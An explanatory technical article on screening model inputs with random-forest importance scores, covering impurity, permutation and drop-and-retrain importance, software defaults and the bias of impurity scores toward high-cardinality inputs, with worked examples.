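# Screening inputs with random-forest importance before using an opaque model: how it is done and what the rankings show

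## What a random forest is and why inputs are screened with one

Random-forest screening reduces the number of inputs to a predictive model. An analyst first trains a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose predictions the software averages. The analyst then uses the forest to score the importance of each input, discards the inputs with low scores, and trains the main model, often a neural network, on the rest. Biologists use the method on genetic data with thousands of columns, and engineers use it on logs from machines with hundreds of sensors.

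A model is trained on a table in which each row is a case, such as a patient. One column holds the outcome the model should predict, and every other column is an input (also called a feature, predictor or variable), such as age or blood pressure. The task is classification if the outcome is a category, such as ill or well, and regression if it is a number. A model should be judged by its error on cases outside the table, because a flexible enough model can reproduce its training cases perfectly, including their noise, a failure called overfitting.

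### Decision trees

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, usually yes-or-no questions about one input at a time. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, gives an example with two inputs, X1 and X2, which both run from 0 to 1. The first question is whether X1 is at most 0.7. If it is not, the tree predicts class 2. If it is, the second question is whether X2 is at most 0.5, and the tree predicts class 2 for "yes" and class 1 for "no". A case with X1 = 0.2 and X2 = 0.7 therefore ends in class 1, and the full reason is that X1 is at most 0.7 and X2 is above 0.5.

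To grow a tree, the software puts all the training cases in one group and searches for the question that best sorts their outcomes. It measures success by impurity, which is how mixed the outcomes within a group are. For a split of group t into a left part L and a right part R, the fall in impurity is

i(t) − p_L · i(L) − p_R · i(R)

where i is the impurity of a group and p_L and p_R are the shares of the cases that go left and right. Take 100 patients, 50 ill and 50 well. One common measure, the Gini index, is one minus the sum of the squared class shares, which here gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Suppose a question about temperature divides them into a group with 40 ill and 10 well and another with 10 ill and 40 well. Each group has an impurity of 0.32, so the fall is 0.18. A question about height that produces groups of 30 and 20 against 20 and 30 lowers the impurity by only 0.02. The software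 picks temperature, then repeats the search inside each new group until the groups are pure or too small to divide.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available without checking whether a worse one would have led to better splits further down. Louppe accepts this shortcut because an exact search for the smallest tree that fits the data would take far too much computing. But the shortcut can overlook inputs that are useful only in combination. Suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, and every combination of switch positions is equally common. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, so neither switch lowers the impurity at the first split, even though the two together determine the outcome completely. Statisticians call this an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

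Single trees can also overfit. Louppe proves that further splits never increase the error on the training cases, so a tree grown until every leaf holds one case has no training error but also fits the noise. Such trees are unstable too, because changing a few cases can change an early split and everything below it.

### From one tree to a forest

A random forest uses that instability by combining many trees, often hundreds, which two random steps make different from one another. First, each tree gets its own random sample of the cases, as large as the original table but drawn with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others never. Second, at every split the software considers only a few randomly chosen inputs and picks the best question about them. For regression, the forest predicts the average of the trees' predictions. For classification, it predicts the class with the most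 votes or the highest average probability.

Averaging helps because the trees make partly different mistakes. Write σ² for the variance of a single tree's prediction, meaning how much it would change with other training data and other random draws, ρ for the correlation between the predictions of two trees, and M for the number of trees. The variance of the forest is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / M

Adding trees shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so beyond a certain point only making the trees less similar can help. Choosing each split from a random subset of inputs lowers ρ, but it also makes each tree somewhat worse, because the best input is sometimes missing from the subset. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the trees share. Louppe shows this trade-off on simulated data with 10 inputs, where the outcome is the sum of five and the other five are pure noise.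 With 50 cases and 10 trees, the forest predicted best when each split considered 8 inputs, slightly better than when it considered all 10. The best number varies between problems, and Louppe warns against generalising from this one.

Considering only a random subset of the inputs at each split also affects screening. An input that would never be chosen over a stronger one can still be chosen at splits where the stronger one is not in the subset, so it can receive some importance score.

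The random samples of cases also make it possible to test the forest without setting data aside. When a tree's sample is drawn with replacement, using N draws from N cases, the chance that a given case is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% unless N is very small. The cases missing from a tree's sample are its out-of-bag cases. To estimate the forest's error, the software predicts each case using only the trees trained without it. This estimate is often as accurate as one from cross-validation, the standard procedure in which an analyst trains the model several times and holds back a different part of the data each time, and it requires only one forest.

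### Opaque models

A model is opaque when people cannot readily follow its path from inputs to prediction, and neural networks are the usual example. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Units in the next layer do the same with those results, and so on to the prediction. While a tree uses only the inputs in the questions on a case's path, a network of this kind normally uses every input in every prediction, including useless ones. Each input's influence is spread over thousands of weights that mean little individually.

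Random forests are useful for screening because, as Louppe points out, they predict well, tolerate noisy inputs, work with both numbers and categories, and can pick up interactions. Getting the importance scores also takes little computation beyond training the forest. Transparency is not a reason to use one, since a forest of 500 deep trees is hardly easier to follow than the opaque model. Common software limits the advantages slightly. For example, *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of input-selection methods, runs its forests in the Python library scikit-learn, lists numerical inputs as a requirement and fills in missing values beforehand.

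### Three aims, three standards

Reports often give several reasons for screening inputs with a random forest. *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025), a study of road accidents, lists lower complexity, less overfitting, shorter training and easier interpretation. These reasons amount to three aims, and a screen can achieve one without achieving another.

If the aim is accuracy, the screen succeeds when the later model makes smaller errors on new cases than it would with all the inputs. *Construction of a classification model for dementia among Brazilian adults* (2026) describes one way to make this comparison. The researchers ranked the inputs with a random forest, then trained a model on the top input alone, then on the top two, and so on down the list, with 300 training runs at each step. They looked for the smallest set with the lowest out-of-bag error.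 They then trained another forest and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on that set, so the test doesn't directly show whether screening would help a neural network.

When inputs are screened to save money, storage or time, a small loss of accuracy is acceptable if the saving is large enough. The analyst has to know how much dropping each input would save, because the forest's importance scores don't include this. A blood test and a question about age may have similar scores but very different prices. Any saving in measurement begins only after the screen, because the forest needs data on every input to rank them.

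The third aim of screening is to give a person a shorter list of inputs to study. A biologist choosing which genes to examine in the laboratory gains little from an accurate model if its inputs leave out the gene that matters. The biologist cannot detect this omission from test error when another input carries the same information.

Suppose a table records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Either column is enough for accurate prediction, and choosing the cheaper one saves money. But someone reading the list of selected inputs to learn which ones are related to the outcome should see both, or at least know that they are interchangeable.

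### The smallest sufficient set and all relevant inputs

The temperature example involves two distinct mathematical tasks. The first is to find a smallest sufficient set of inputs, which statisticians call a Markov boundary. Once the inputs in this set are known, the other columns add no information about the outcome, and removing any input from the set would lose information. The second task is to find all relevant inputs, meaning every column that carries information about the outcome, either alone or in combination with others.

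An input is strongly relevant if the other columns together cannot replace what it contributes. It is weakly relevant if it carries information that other columns can also supply. If flipping either of two switches turns a lamp on or off, each switch is strongly relevant, although neither switch's position is informative by itself. If a table records the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, both columns are only weakly relevant, however closely the outcome depends on temperature, because either can replace the other.

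*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) proves that every smallest sufficient set contains all the strongly relevant inputs, no irrelevant ones, and possibly some weakly relevant ones. The choice of weakly relevant inputs can be arbitrary, because the smallest set is in general not unique, as *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints* (2017) notes. If the data record temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, one analyst may keep Celsius and another Fahrenheit, and both are right. If two genes are always active together, an equally arbitrary choice could lead a laboratory to study the wrong one.

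A ranking only orders the inputs, so it solves neither task by itself. For finding a small sufficient set, Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, name recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring inputs. For finding all relevant inputs, they name Boruta and VITA, two algorithms that also start from forest scores. Louppe instead changes the forest to suit the task, recommending an ordinary forest tuned for accuracy to find a good predictive subset, even though it may pass over redundant inputs. To find everything relevant, Louppe prefers trees that choose their splitting inputs entirely at random and make one branch for each value, though the scores may take a very large number of trees to settle.

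All these procedures use global importance, which gives each input one score, summed or averaged over all cases. Local importance measures how much an input contributes to the prediction for a single case. An input can matter greatly for a few cases and still have a low global score.

### The practice since 2001

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method under its present name in *Random Forests* (2001), combining two random steps that already existed. He had proposed averaging over random samples of cases in 1994, and Amit and colleagues had tried random subsets of inputs on handwritten characters in 1997. Louppe credits part of the method's later success to the free software that Breiman released. *SelectArena* cites the 2001 paper as the source of the forest score it tests. In genomics, *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* uses a forest as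 a first stage that passes its top-ranked inputs to a further selection step.

Random forests are also still used to screen inputs for neural networks. In *Multi-System Genetic Architecture of Hypermobile Ehlers–Danlos Syndrome*, Shirvani, Shirvani and Holick (2026) studied 35,923 rare genetic variants in 116 people and used a random forest to select inputs for a network with three hidden layers.

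In *Predicting Wind Turbine Power Using Machine Learning and Weather Forecasts*, Boodhoo, Triguero and colleagues (2026) wanted to find hours of low output when engineers could service a 7-megawatt turbine in Scotland. Their 2019 data had about 900 columns, including weather measurements and readings from inside the turbine, such as blade angles and brake states. They ranked the columns with a random forest and kept the four highest-scoring weather inputs: wind speed, wind direction, air pressure and air temperature. They excluded the internal readings regardless of score because the model was meant to work for other turbines, where such readings may be hard to get. The shortlist therefore reflects the availability of data as much as the forest's ranking. Physics supports most of the shortlist, since the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed and with the density of the air, which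 depends on pressure and temperature.

Boodhoo and colleagues fed the four inputs into a network with hidden layers of 80 and 60 units, or roughly 5,300 adjustable numbers. For comparison, they fitted a linear regression using only wind speed, the top input. With a year of training data, the network's average error on test cases was 194 kilowatts, against 441 for the regression. The two models differ in type as well as number of inputs, so the gap cannot show how much the three extra inputs contributed. The study also cannot show that screening improved accuracy, because it does not report results for a network trained on all the columns, or the scores and cut-off used to choose the four inputs.

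Boodhoo and colleagues were more concerned with cost, and wanted a model that runs on weather data anyone can obtain. Their test results overstate how well the model does this, because they shuffled the four-minute records before dividing them, leaving many test records only minutes away from training records. When they fed the network forecasts for a weather station about 14 miles from the turbine, the average error was 1,462 kilowatts, still below the regression's 2,073 but more than seven times the test-set error.

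## Computing the ranking: impurity and permutation scores

A random forest can contain many thousands of splits, which an importance score condenses into one number per input. The crudest method is to count how often the trees split on each input. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, call this count naive. It gives a split that divides half the cases the same weight as one that divides only two.

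Most analysts use impurity importance, which is computed as the trees are trained, or permutation importance, which measures how much the forest's predictions worsen when an input is shuffled. A slower alternative is to drop each input in turn and retrain the forest. These methods can rank inputs differently even for a tree with only two splits.

### Impurity importance

Impurity importance adds up the falls in impurity from all the splits on an input. Analysts also know it as mean decrease in impurity (MDI) or Gini importance. In symbols, the Gini index of a group t, in which class k makes up a share p_k of the cases, is

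i(t) = 1 − Σ p_k²

Louppe gives this number a concrete meaning. If someone labelled a random case from the group by drawing a class in proportion to the shares, the Gini index would be the chance of a wrong label. For a numerical outcome y, the usual impurity is the variance within the group,

i(t) = (1 / N_t) · Σ (y − ȳ_t)²

where N_t is the number of cases in the group and ȳ_t is their average outcome. When the outcome takes only the values 0 and 1, the variance is exactly half the Gini index, so both lead to the same trees and the same ranking.

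A split deep in a tree affects few cases, so the software weights each fall by the share of the tree's cases that reach the split. In a forest of M trees, the impurity importance of input j is

Imp(j) = (1 / M) · Σ (N_t / N) · Δi(t)

where the sum runs over every split on input j in every tree, Δi(t) is the fall in impurity at that split, and N is the number of cases in the tree's sample.

Take a single tree and 100 cases, 50 of them positive, so that the impurity at the start is 0.5. A question about input A divides them into a group of 60 with 45 positives and a group of 40 with 5 positives. The Gini indices of these groups are 0.375 and 0.21875, and the fall is

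0.5 − 0.6 × 0.375 − 0.4 × 0.21875 = 0.1875

All 100 cases pass through this split, so A receives the full 0.1875. A split on input B then divides the group of 60 into 40 cases with 36 positives and 20 cases with 9 positives, whose Gini indices are 0.18 and 0.495. The Gini index within the group falls by 0.375 − (40/60) × 0.18 − (20/60) × 0.495 = 0.09. Only 60 of the 100 cases reach this split, so B receives 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054.

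Some software, including the Python library scikit-learn, then divides every score by the total so that the scores sum to 1. The total here is 0.2415, which gives A about 0.78 and B about 0.22. In a forest, an input's score is its average over all the trees, and trees that never use the input count as zero. If a second tree made no split on B, B's unscaled score would halve to 0.027.

Scaled scores do not show whether the forest has learned anything. When a tree grows until every leaf is pure, the falls in impurity at its splits add up to the impurity it started with. This can happen even if every input is random noise, as long as no two cases with different outcomes have identical inputs. Twenty similar columns of noise would each get a scaled score of about 0.05, and one of them would still rank first.

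Interactions also produce odd scores in single trees. In the earlier example of the lamp with two switches, the switch that a tree splits on first scores zero and the other scores the whole 0.5. Both switches score 0.25 only when the scores are averaged over many trees, some of which split first on one switch and some on the other.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a trained model predicts after someone scrambles one column. The procedure is as follows:

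1. Train the forest and compute its score s, such as its accuracy, on cases that it did not train on.
2. Shuffle the values of input j among those cases, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Let the same forest predict the altered cases and record the new score.
4. Repeat the shuffle K times, average the new scores and subtract the average from s.
5. Restore the column and move on to the next input.

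In the notation of scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a chapter of the library's user guide, the importance of input j is

i_j = s − (1 / K) · Σ s_k,j

where s_k,j is the score after the k-th shuffle. With an error measure instead of a score, the signs are reversed.

The tree with inputs A and B can serve again. Suppose that 100 new cases follow the same pattern as the training cases, and that the tree predicts the more common class in each leaf:

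| Input A | Input B | Cases | Positive | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | 36 | positive | 36 |
| yes | no | 20 | 9 | negative | 11 |
| no | yes | 20 | 3 | negative | 17 |
| no | no | 20 | 2 | negative | 18 |

The tree classifies 82 of the 100 cases correctly, so s = 0.82. Shuffling B does not change the predictions for the 40 cases with "no" for A, because the tree does not use B for them. Each of the other 60 receives a "yes" for B with probability 0.6, whatever its outcome, since 60 of the 100 values in the column are "yes". On average, the tree now gets 27 of the 45 positives and 6 of the 15 negatives right, so it classifies 33 of these 60 cases correctly instead of 47. Three shuffles might give accuracies of 0.66, 0.70 and 0.68. Their average is 0.68, and the importance of B is 0.82 − 0.68 = 0.14.

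The same calculation for A gives an average accuracy of 0.608 and an importance of 0.212. Both methods rank A first, but the gap between A and B is wider with impurity scores. B's impurity score is less than a third of A's, while its permutation score is about two-thirds of A's.

The cases in step 1 should be new to the trees because a fully grown tree partly memorises its training cases. If one input is a column of random numbers, the tree will still use it in some of its lowest splits, where it happens to separate the last few training cases correctly. Shuffling the column among the training cases disrupts those memorised answers, so the error rises and the column looks useful. These splits don't help on new cases, so shuffling the column there makes no difference on average.

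Out-of-bag cases make a separate test set unnecessary, and they can be used in two ways. Louppe's formula compares the error of the forest's combined out-of-bag predictions before and after an input's values are shuffled. The method in the manual of the R package randomForest, *Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression* (Breiman, Cutler and colleagues, 2024), instead measures the rise in error for each tree and averages the rises.

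By default, randomForest then divides this average by its standard error. Liaw (2010), the package's maintainer, says in a mailing-list message titled *randomForest* that the standard error is the standard deviation of the rises divided by the square root of the number of trees. The scaled score therefore grows with the number of trees. If shuffling an input raises the error by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across trees, the scaled score is about 4.5 with 500 trees and about 8.9 with 2,000, although the input matters just as much in both cases. For this reason, Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting the size of this score. Dividing by the standard error can also change the order of the inputs, because the rises vary more for some inputs than for others.

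A worked example in scikit-learn's user guide shows why one shuffle is not enough. It uses a linear model that predicts diabetes progression and explains 35.6% of the variation in outcomes on held-out patients. Over 30 shuffles, a blood measurement labelled s5 has an average importance of 0.204 and body-mass index has an average of 0.176, each with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the scores are normally distributed, a single shuffle of each column would rank body-mass index above s5 about one time in three.

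The choice of accuracy measure also matters. The same example lists only inputs whose average importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. Four inputs pass when the measure is the share of variation explained, but only three pass when it is the average percentage error, which excludes sex. The scikit-learn guide warns that the choice can be critical when one class is much rarer than the other. It also recommends checking that the model predicts well before ranking inputs with it, since an input that a bad model hardly uses may be very important to a good one.

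### Dropping an input and retraining

Both scores so far describe a forest that trained with every input. An analyst who screens inputs is going to delete some columns and train a new model, which can adapt to their absence. Drop-and-retrain importance measures the loss after this adaptation:

D_j = (error of a forest trained without input j) − (error of the forest trained with all inputs)

As with permutation, the errors should be measured on cases that the trees did not see in training. In the example, a tree trained without B predicts "positive" for every case with "yes" for A and classifies 80 of the 100 new cases correctly. Dropping B therefore lowers accuracy by only 0.02. Shuffling B lowered it by 0.14 because the original tree still used B's scrambled values. A tree trained without A classifies 68 cases correctly, so dropping A lowers accuracy by 0.14.

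| | Impurity | Permutation | Drop and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How well splits on the input sorted the cases | How much the trained forest relies on the input's values | How much accuracy a new forest loses without the input |
| Cases it uses | Training cases | Out-of-bag or held-out cases | Training cases to refit, unseen cases to measure error |
| Extra work for p inputs | Almost none | K × p rounds of prediction | p more forests |
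| Unscaled scores of A and B | 0.1875 and 0.054 | 0.212 and 0.14 | 0.14 and 0.02 |

Retraining comes closest to what screening does, but its computing time rises quickly with the number of columns. A table of 900 columns, roughly the size of the wind-turbine data in the previous section, requires 900 forests in addition to the original. At one minute per forest, that takes 15 hours, and repeating it with ten seeds would take about six days. For the 35,923 genetic variants in the Ehlers–Danlos study, a single round at the same speed would take 25 days. Permutation with five shuffles needs 4,500 rounds of prediction for the 900 columns but no further training.

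Small differences are also hard to detect, because a retrained forest differs from the original in its random draws as well as in the missing column. The method also removes only one column at a time. In the earlier table with temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, each temperature column scores near zero, yet dropping both could make the model much less accurate. A sensible compromise is to rank all the inputs with a score that is quick to compute, and retrain only to check the few near the cut-off or a whole group that the analyst plans to discard.

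Both scores take little compute, but impurity importance is biased towards inputs with many distinct values, and permutation importance can understate the importance of inputs that correlate with others.

### Settings that change the ranking

The fewer trees a forest has, the more its ranking depends on chance. Porvatov and colleagues, citing earlier work by Lange and others, write that importance scores generally need far more trees to stabilize than predictions do. In their extreme example, several inputs are virtually identical, so which one a tree splits on is arbitrary. This barely affects the prediction but determines which input's importance score increases. Breiman sometimes used up to 5,000 trees when he had many inputs and wanted stable scores.

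Impurity importance is an average over independently grown trees, so its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trees, and halving the error takes four times as many. Porvatov and colleagues recommend first tuning the forest for accuracy on out-of-bag cases, then adding trees, with the other settings fixed, until the scores stop changing. The ranking may still be changing after the out-of-bag error has levelled off.

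Trying fewer inputs at each split gives weaker inputs more chances to be chosen. If the software tries only one input per split, it picks that input at random, so even useless inputs get some importance.

At each split, a random forest considers only a random subset of the inputs. Suppose that 10 of 900 inputs carry information. A common default for the subset size is the square root of the number of inputs, here 30. About 71% of subsets that size contain none of the 10, so most splits can use only noise. With subsets of 300, a third of the inputs, this happens less than 2% of the time. R Documentation's *Ranger*, the manual of a fast R package for random forests, recommends raising both the subset size and the number of trees when there are many inputs.

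Minimum leaf size limits how far the trees divide the cases. With a minimum of one, they keep splitting groups of three or four cases, where almost any input can separate the outcomes by chance. Each of these splits adds little to an input's importance score, but there are many of them. A larger minimum prevents these splits, but it can also hide real effects in small groups. If every leaf must hold at least 10 cases, no split can isolate a group of eight, and an input that matters only for those eight may get no credit.

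The random seed is the number that starts the software's random draws. It determines which cases each tree trains on and which inputs each split considers. The seed can matter even when every tree trains on all the cases and every split considers all the inputs, because scikit-learn examines the inputs in random order at each split, and that order can break ties between equally good splits.

### Software defaults and repeated seeds

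Analysts who write only "random forest importance" may have used quite different procedures. The table compares the classification defaults of scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* and the two R packages, where p is the number of inputs.

| Default | scikit-learn | randomForest | ranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Inputs tried per split | √p | √p | √p |
| Minimum leaf size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
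| Importance without further settings | Impurity, summing to 1 | Impurity, not summing to 1 | None |
| Permutation importance | Separate function | On request, divided by its standard error | On request, not divided |

For regression, randomForest by default tries a third of the inputs at each split, while ranger tries the square root of the number of inputs, so the two can rank the inputs in the same table differently. Both packages also have a node-size setting that defaults to 1 for classification and 5 for regression. In ranger, this is the smallest group that it will try to split, so leaves can have fewer than five observations. A separate setting controls the minimum leaf size.

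The scikit-learn function for permutation importance accepts either training or held-out cases, so the analyst has to supply the held-out ones. The function shuffles each column five times and sets no seed, according to Debian Linux's copy of the source code, *_permutation_importance.py*. In the diabetes example, five shuffles would still rank body-mass index ahead of s5 nearly one time in five.

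Defaults also change between versions. Before version 0.22, scikit-learn grew only 10 trees by default, so the random error in a ranking from old code may be about three times as large as with today's 100. The June release notes, scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), list no change to the importance score or to the defaults in the table. According to the notes, however, forests now use case weights to draw each tree's sample, so an analyst who weights the cases may get a different ranking after updating. A report of a ranking should therefore give the type of score, the software version and all the settings.

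Because scikit-learn sets no seed by default, running the same code twice on the same data gives different scores. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable, but another seed could still give a different ranking. Suppose an analyst keeps the top 20 inputs, and one input ranks 18th, 22nd, 19th, 25th and 21st with five different seeds. Whether a single run keeps that input depends on the seed, and the output of one run would not show this.

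Rankings can change with the random seed, so it helps to train the forest with perhaps 10 or 20 seeds and record each input's average score and range of ranks. If inputs keep crossing the cut-off, either the forest has too few trees or their scores are too close to rank reliably. Ten forests of 500 trees take about as much computing as one of 5,000, and their average impurity scores are about as precise, but only the separate forests show how much the ranks vary. Repeating the permutation shuffles on one trained forest is not a substitute, because it leaves out the randomness in training.

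Changing the random seed does not change the cases used to compute the ranking. With 116 patients, the ranking may be stable across thousands of trees and dozens of seeds but very different for another 116 patients. To estimate the uncertainty that comes from the sample of patients, the analyst has to repeat the ranking on different random subsets of the cases.

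## Why impurity scores favour inputs with many distinct values

Impurity importance tends to give a useless input with many distinct values a higher score than a useless input with few, and sometimes a higher score than a useful input with few. Repeating the ranking with other seeds or other cases cannot reveal this bias, because it pushes the scores in the same direction every time. Statisticians call the number of distinct values an input's cardinality. A yes-or-no question has a cardinality of two, while a blood measurement recorded to several decimals may differ for every patient.

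The bias comes from the number of possible splits, the way forests sample cases, and the use of the same cases to choose and score each split.

### More possible splits

A two-category input offers the software only one way to divide the cases at a split. If an input has k unordered categories, such as blood groups, the software can put any of them on one side and the rest on the other, which gives

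2^(k−1) − 1

possible splits. That is 1 for two categories, 7 for four and 511 for ten. A numerical input with n distinct values has n − 1 cut points. Because the tree compares inputs by their best splits, an input with more possible splits has more chances of a lucky one. Suppose a split on a useless input has a 5% chance of looking good. With seven independent tries, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The seven splits of a four-category input overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but it is still well above 5%.

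A useless input with many categories can, by chance, look as strong as one that really matters. Suppose coin flips decide the outcomes of 120 cases, and a useless column divides them into 20 categories of six cases each. Some categories will be mostly positive by chance and others mostly negative. A split that puts the mostly positive categories on one side leaves, on average, about 66% positives there and 34% on the other side, which lowers the Gini index by about 0.049. A two-category input that really matters, with 65% positives in one category and 35% in the other, lowers the index by about 0.045.

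The size of the advantage depends on the software. Scikit-learn's forests require numeric inputs, so an analyst may code ten categories as 0 to 9, which leaves nine possible splits instead of the 511 available when the categories can be divided into any two groups.

Collecting more data does not remove the preference. In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) prove that when trees have limited depth and no input carries any information, the numerical inputs' share of total importance approaches 100% as the number of cases grows. The number of cut points on a numerical input grows with the data, while the number of ways to divide a fixed set of categories stays the same.

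In another example from the same paper, the outcome is the sum of a numerical input X, a two-valued input Z and random noise, each with a variance of 1. After a tree has split on Z, every case in a group has the same value of Z, so the tree can't split on Z there again. All the remaining splits use X, including the many that only fit noise. In a fully grown tree, X gets two-thirds of the scaled importance and Z gets one-third, although they contribute equally to the outcome.

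These proofs leave out the two random steps of a forest, but Li and Melikechi found the same pattern in simulated forests. They used 200 cases, 25 numerical inputs and 25 two-valued ones, with five of each kind affecting the outcome. Standard forests regularly ranked all 25 numerical inputs, including the 20 useless ones, above every two-valued input.

### Drawing cases with replacement

Drawing each tree's cases with replacement exaggerates chance associations. Suppose a category contains six cases, three of them positive. A tree's sample may include one of the positive cases three times and leave out two of the negative ones, so the category looks mostly positive in that sample.

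Strobl and colleagues isolated this effect with the chi-squared test, which checks whether two categorical columns are related. They generated 1,000 data sets in which the inputs were unrelated to the outcome, so the test's p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values did so in the original data but shifted towards zero in samples drawn with replacement, especially for inputs with many categories. Such inputs have few cases per category, so repeating or omitting one case changes the proportions more.

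Even when an input is unrelated to the outcome, the original data depart from perfect independence by chance, and redrawing the cases with replacement adds about as much random departure again. By a rough calculation, this doubles the test statistic on average in large samples. If the outcome has two classes, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time then gives one about 17% of the time for a two-category input and about 72% of the time for a 20-category input. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the samples drawn from it grow too. Drawing a smaller sample without replacement, typically 63% of the cases, removes the effect.

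### Scoring a split on the cases that chose it

Impurity importance measures how well a split works on the same cases used to choose it. On those cases the fall in impurity is never negative, so even a split on pure noise adds to an input's score. Averaging over many trees doesn't help because, as Loecher (2020) points out in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, the falls in impurity are all positive and so can't cancel out the way errors in the trees' predictions partly do.

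An example in scikit-learn's documentation, *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, separates the effect of scoring on training cases from the effect of the number of cut points. A forest predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, using real passenger data and two columns of random values. One random column has a different number for every passenger, and the other has only three values. The forest classified every training passenger correctly, but only 81.4% of the test passengers. Impurity importance ranked the column of distinct numbers among the most important inputs. The three-valued column scored far lower because it has fewer cut points, but still above zero because the score uses training cases. Permutation importance on the test passengers was close to zero for both columns.

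A shuffled copy of a real column can get a high impurity score in the same way. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, used data on RNA editing, in which plant cells change single letters of the RNA copied from their DNA. The task was to predict which of 876 sites the cells edit. Of the 43 inputs, 41 had four categories each, mostly the letters next to the site, and the other two were numerical estimates of folding energy. Loecher added a 44th input, a shuffled copy of one energy column, which kept all the distinct values but broke any link with the outcome. It had the fourth-highest impurity importance, so a screen that kept the top ten inputs would have kept it.

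### A simulation with a known answer

Strobl and colleagues tested the importance scores on simulated data in which they knew which inputs mattered. Each data set had 120 cases, a two-class outcome and five inputs. One input was numerical, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times.

In the first version, none of the inputs affected the outcome, so a fair score would be similar for all of them. But the average impurity importance was much higher for the numerical input and the inputs with many categories. The number of times the trees split on each input showed the same bias, though less strongly.

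In the second version, only the two-category input affected the outcome. At the strongest setting, 30% of cases were positive in one category and 70% in the other. Even then, the input's average impurity importance was only slightly higher than when it had no effect, and the scores did not identify it as the useful input. In Loecher's repetition of the experiment, with 35% and 65% positive, the one useful input had the lowest average score of the five.

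Permutation importance did better, averaging close to zero for useless inputs regardless of how many categories they had. But the scores varied more from run to run for inputs with many categories, so a useless 20-category input could still rank first in a single run. The standard forest splits on such an input in more trees and closer to the top, so shuffling it changes the predictions for more cases, which can make them more or less accurate.

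The table shows how often the useful input had the highest permutation importance, not divided by its standard error. The corrected forest is a conditional inference forest, which uses a statistical test to choose the input for each split before searching for a cut point.

| Positive cases in the two categories | Standard forest | Corrected forest, with replacement | Corrected forest, without replacement |
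|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19.4% | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| 40% and 60% | 41.3% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| 35% and 65% | 70.1% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| 30% and 70% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

Picking one of the five inputs at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the standard forest did no better than guessing when the effect was weakest. Dividing its scores by the standard error helped a little, raising its four success rates to 23.4%, 49.7%, 77.0% and 95.6%. Drawing cases without replacement made almost no difference to the standard forest, because the bias from the number of possible splits is much stronger than the bias from repeated cases.

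The bias also made the forest's predictions worse. With the strongest effect, the standard forest misclassified 40.3% of test cases, and the corrected forest, sampled without replacement, misclassified 33.8%. The best possible error was 30%. The difference was much smaller on the RNA data, 29.0% versus 27.9%.

### How depth and leaf size limit the bias

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, worked out how much impurity importance useless inputs can collect. Let G be the total importance of all the useless inputs in a tree. Even for the tree that makes this total largest, its expected value is at most

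C · d · log(np) / m

where d is the maximum depth of the tree, m is the minimum leaf size, n is the number of cases, p is the number of inputs, and C is a constant.

Every group in a tree results from at most d cuts, and the proof shows that n cases and p inputs allow at most (np)^d different groups. With more groups to choose from, the best one looks better by chance, but this effect grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is at most d · log(np). The formula divides by m because averages over more cases vary less by chance.

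Doubling the minimum leaf size halves the bound if the depth stays the same. With 1,000 cases, going from 50 to 100 inputs raises the bound by only about 6%. If all the inputs have a limited number of categories, log(np) becomes log(p), which agrees with the finding that useless numerical inputs score higher.

The proof assumes that the useless inputs are independent of one another and of the useful ones, and that the forest draws cases without replacement. It also doesn't give a value for C, so an analyst can't calculate a correction to subtract from the scores. But the scores do depend on leaf size. Li and colleagues prove that when no input matters and the leaves are large enough, the worst-case total is at least log(p) / (Cm). They also simulated 200 cases with the same five types of input as Strobl and colleagues. When they raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50, the scores of the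 useless inputs dropped sharply.

### Scoring splits on out-of-bag cases

The most direct remedy is to keep the forest but score each tree's splits on its out-of-bag cases, which the tree did not train on. Recalculating the fall in impurity on these cases doesn't work alone, because the fall still can't be negative. A useless split gets credit whenever the out-of-bag outcomes on its two sides differ, even if they differ in the opposite direction from the training outcomes.

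Li and colleagues solve this with a score called MDI-oob, which checks whether the direction holds up. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, half of the 100 training cases are positive. The split on A raises the predicted share of positives to 0.75 for 60 cases and lowers it to 0.125 for the other 40. The contribution of A is therefore +0.25 for the first group and −0.375 for the second. Multiplying each case's contribution by its outcome, 1 or 0, and averaging over the training cases gives

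(45 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.375) / 100 = 0.094

This is half of A's Gini score of 0.1875, because the calculation uses the variance instead of the Gini index. MDI-oob takes the same average over the out-of-bag cases. If A were useless and half of the out-of-bag cases in each group were positive, the score would be (30 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.375) / 100 = 0. If the pattern were reversed, the score would be negative.

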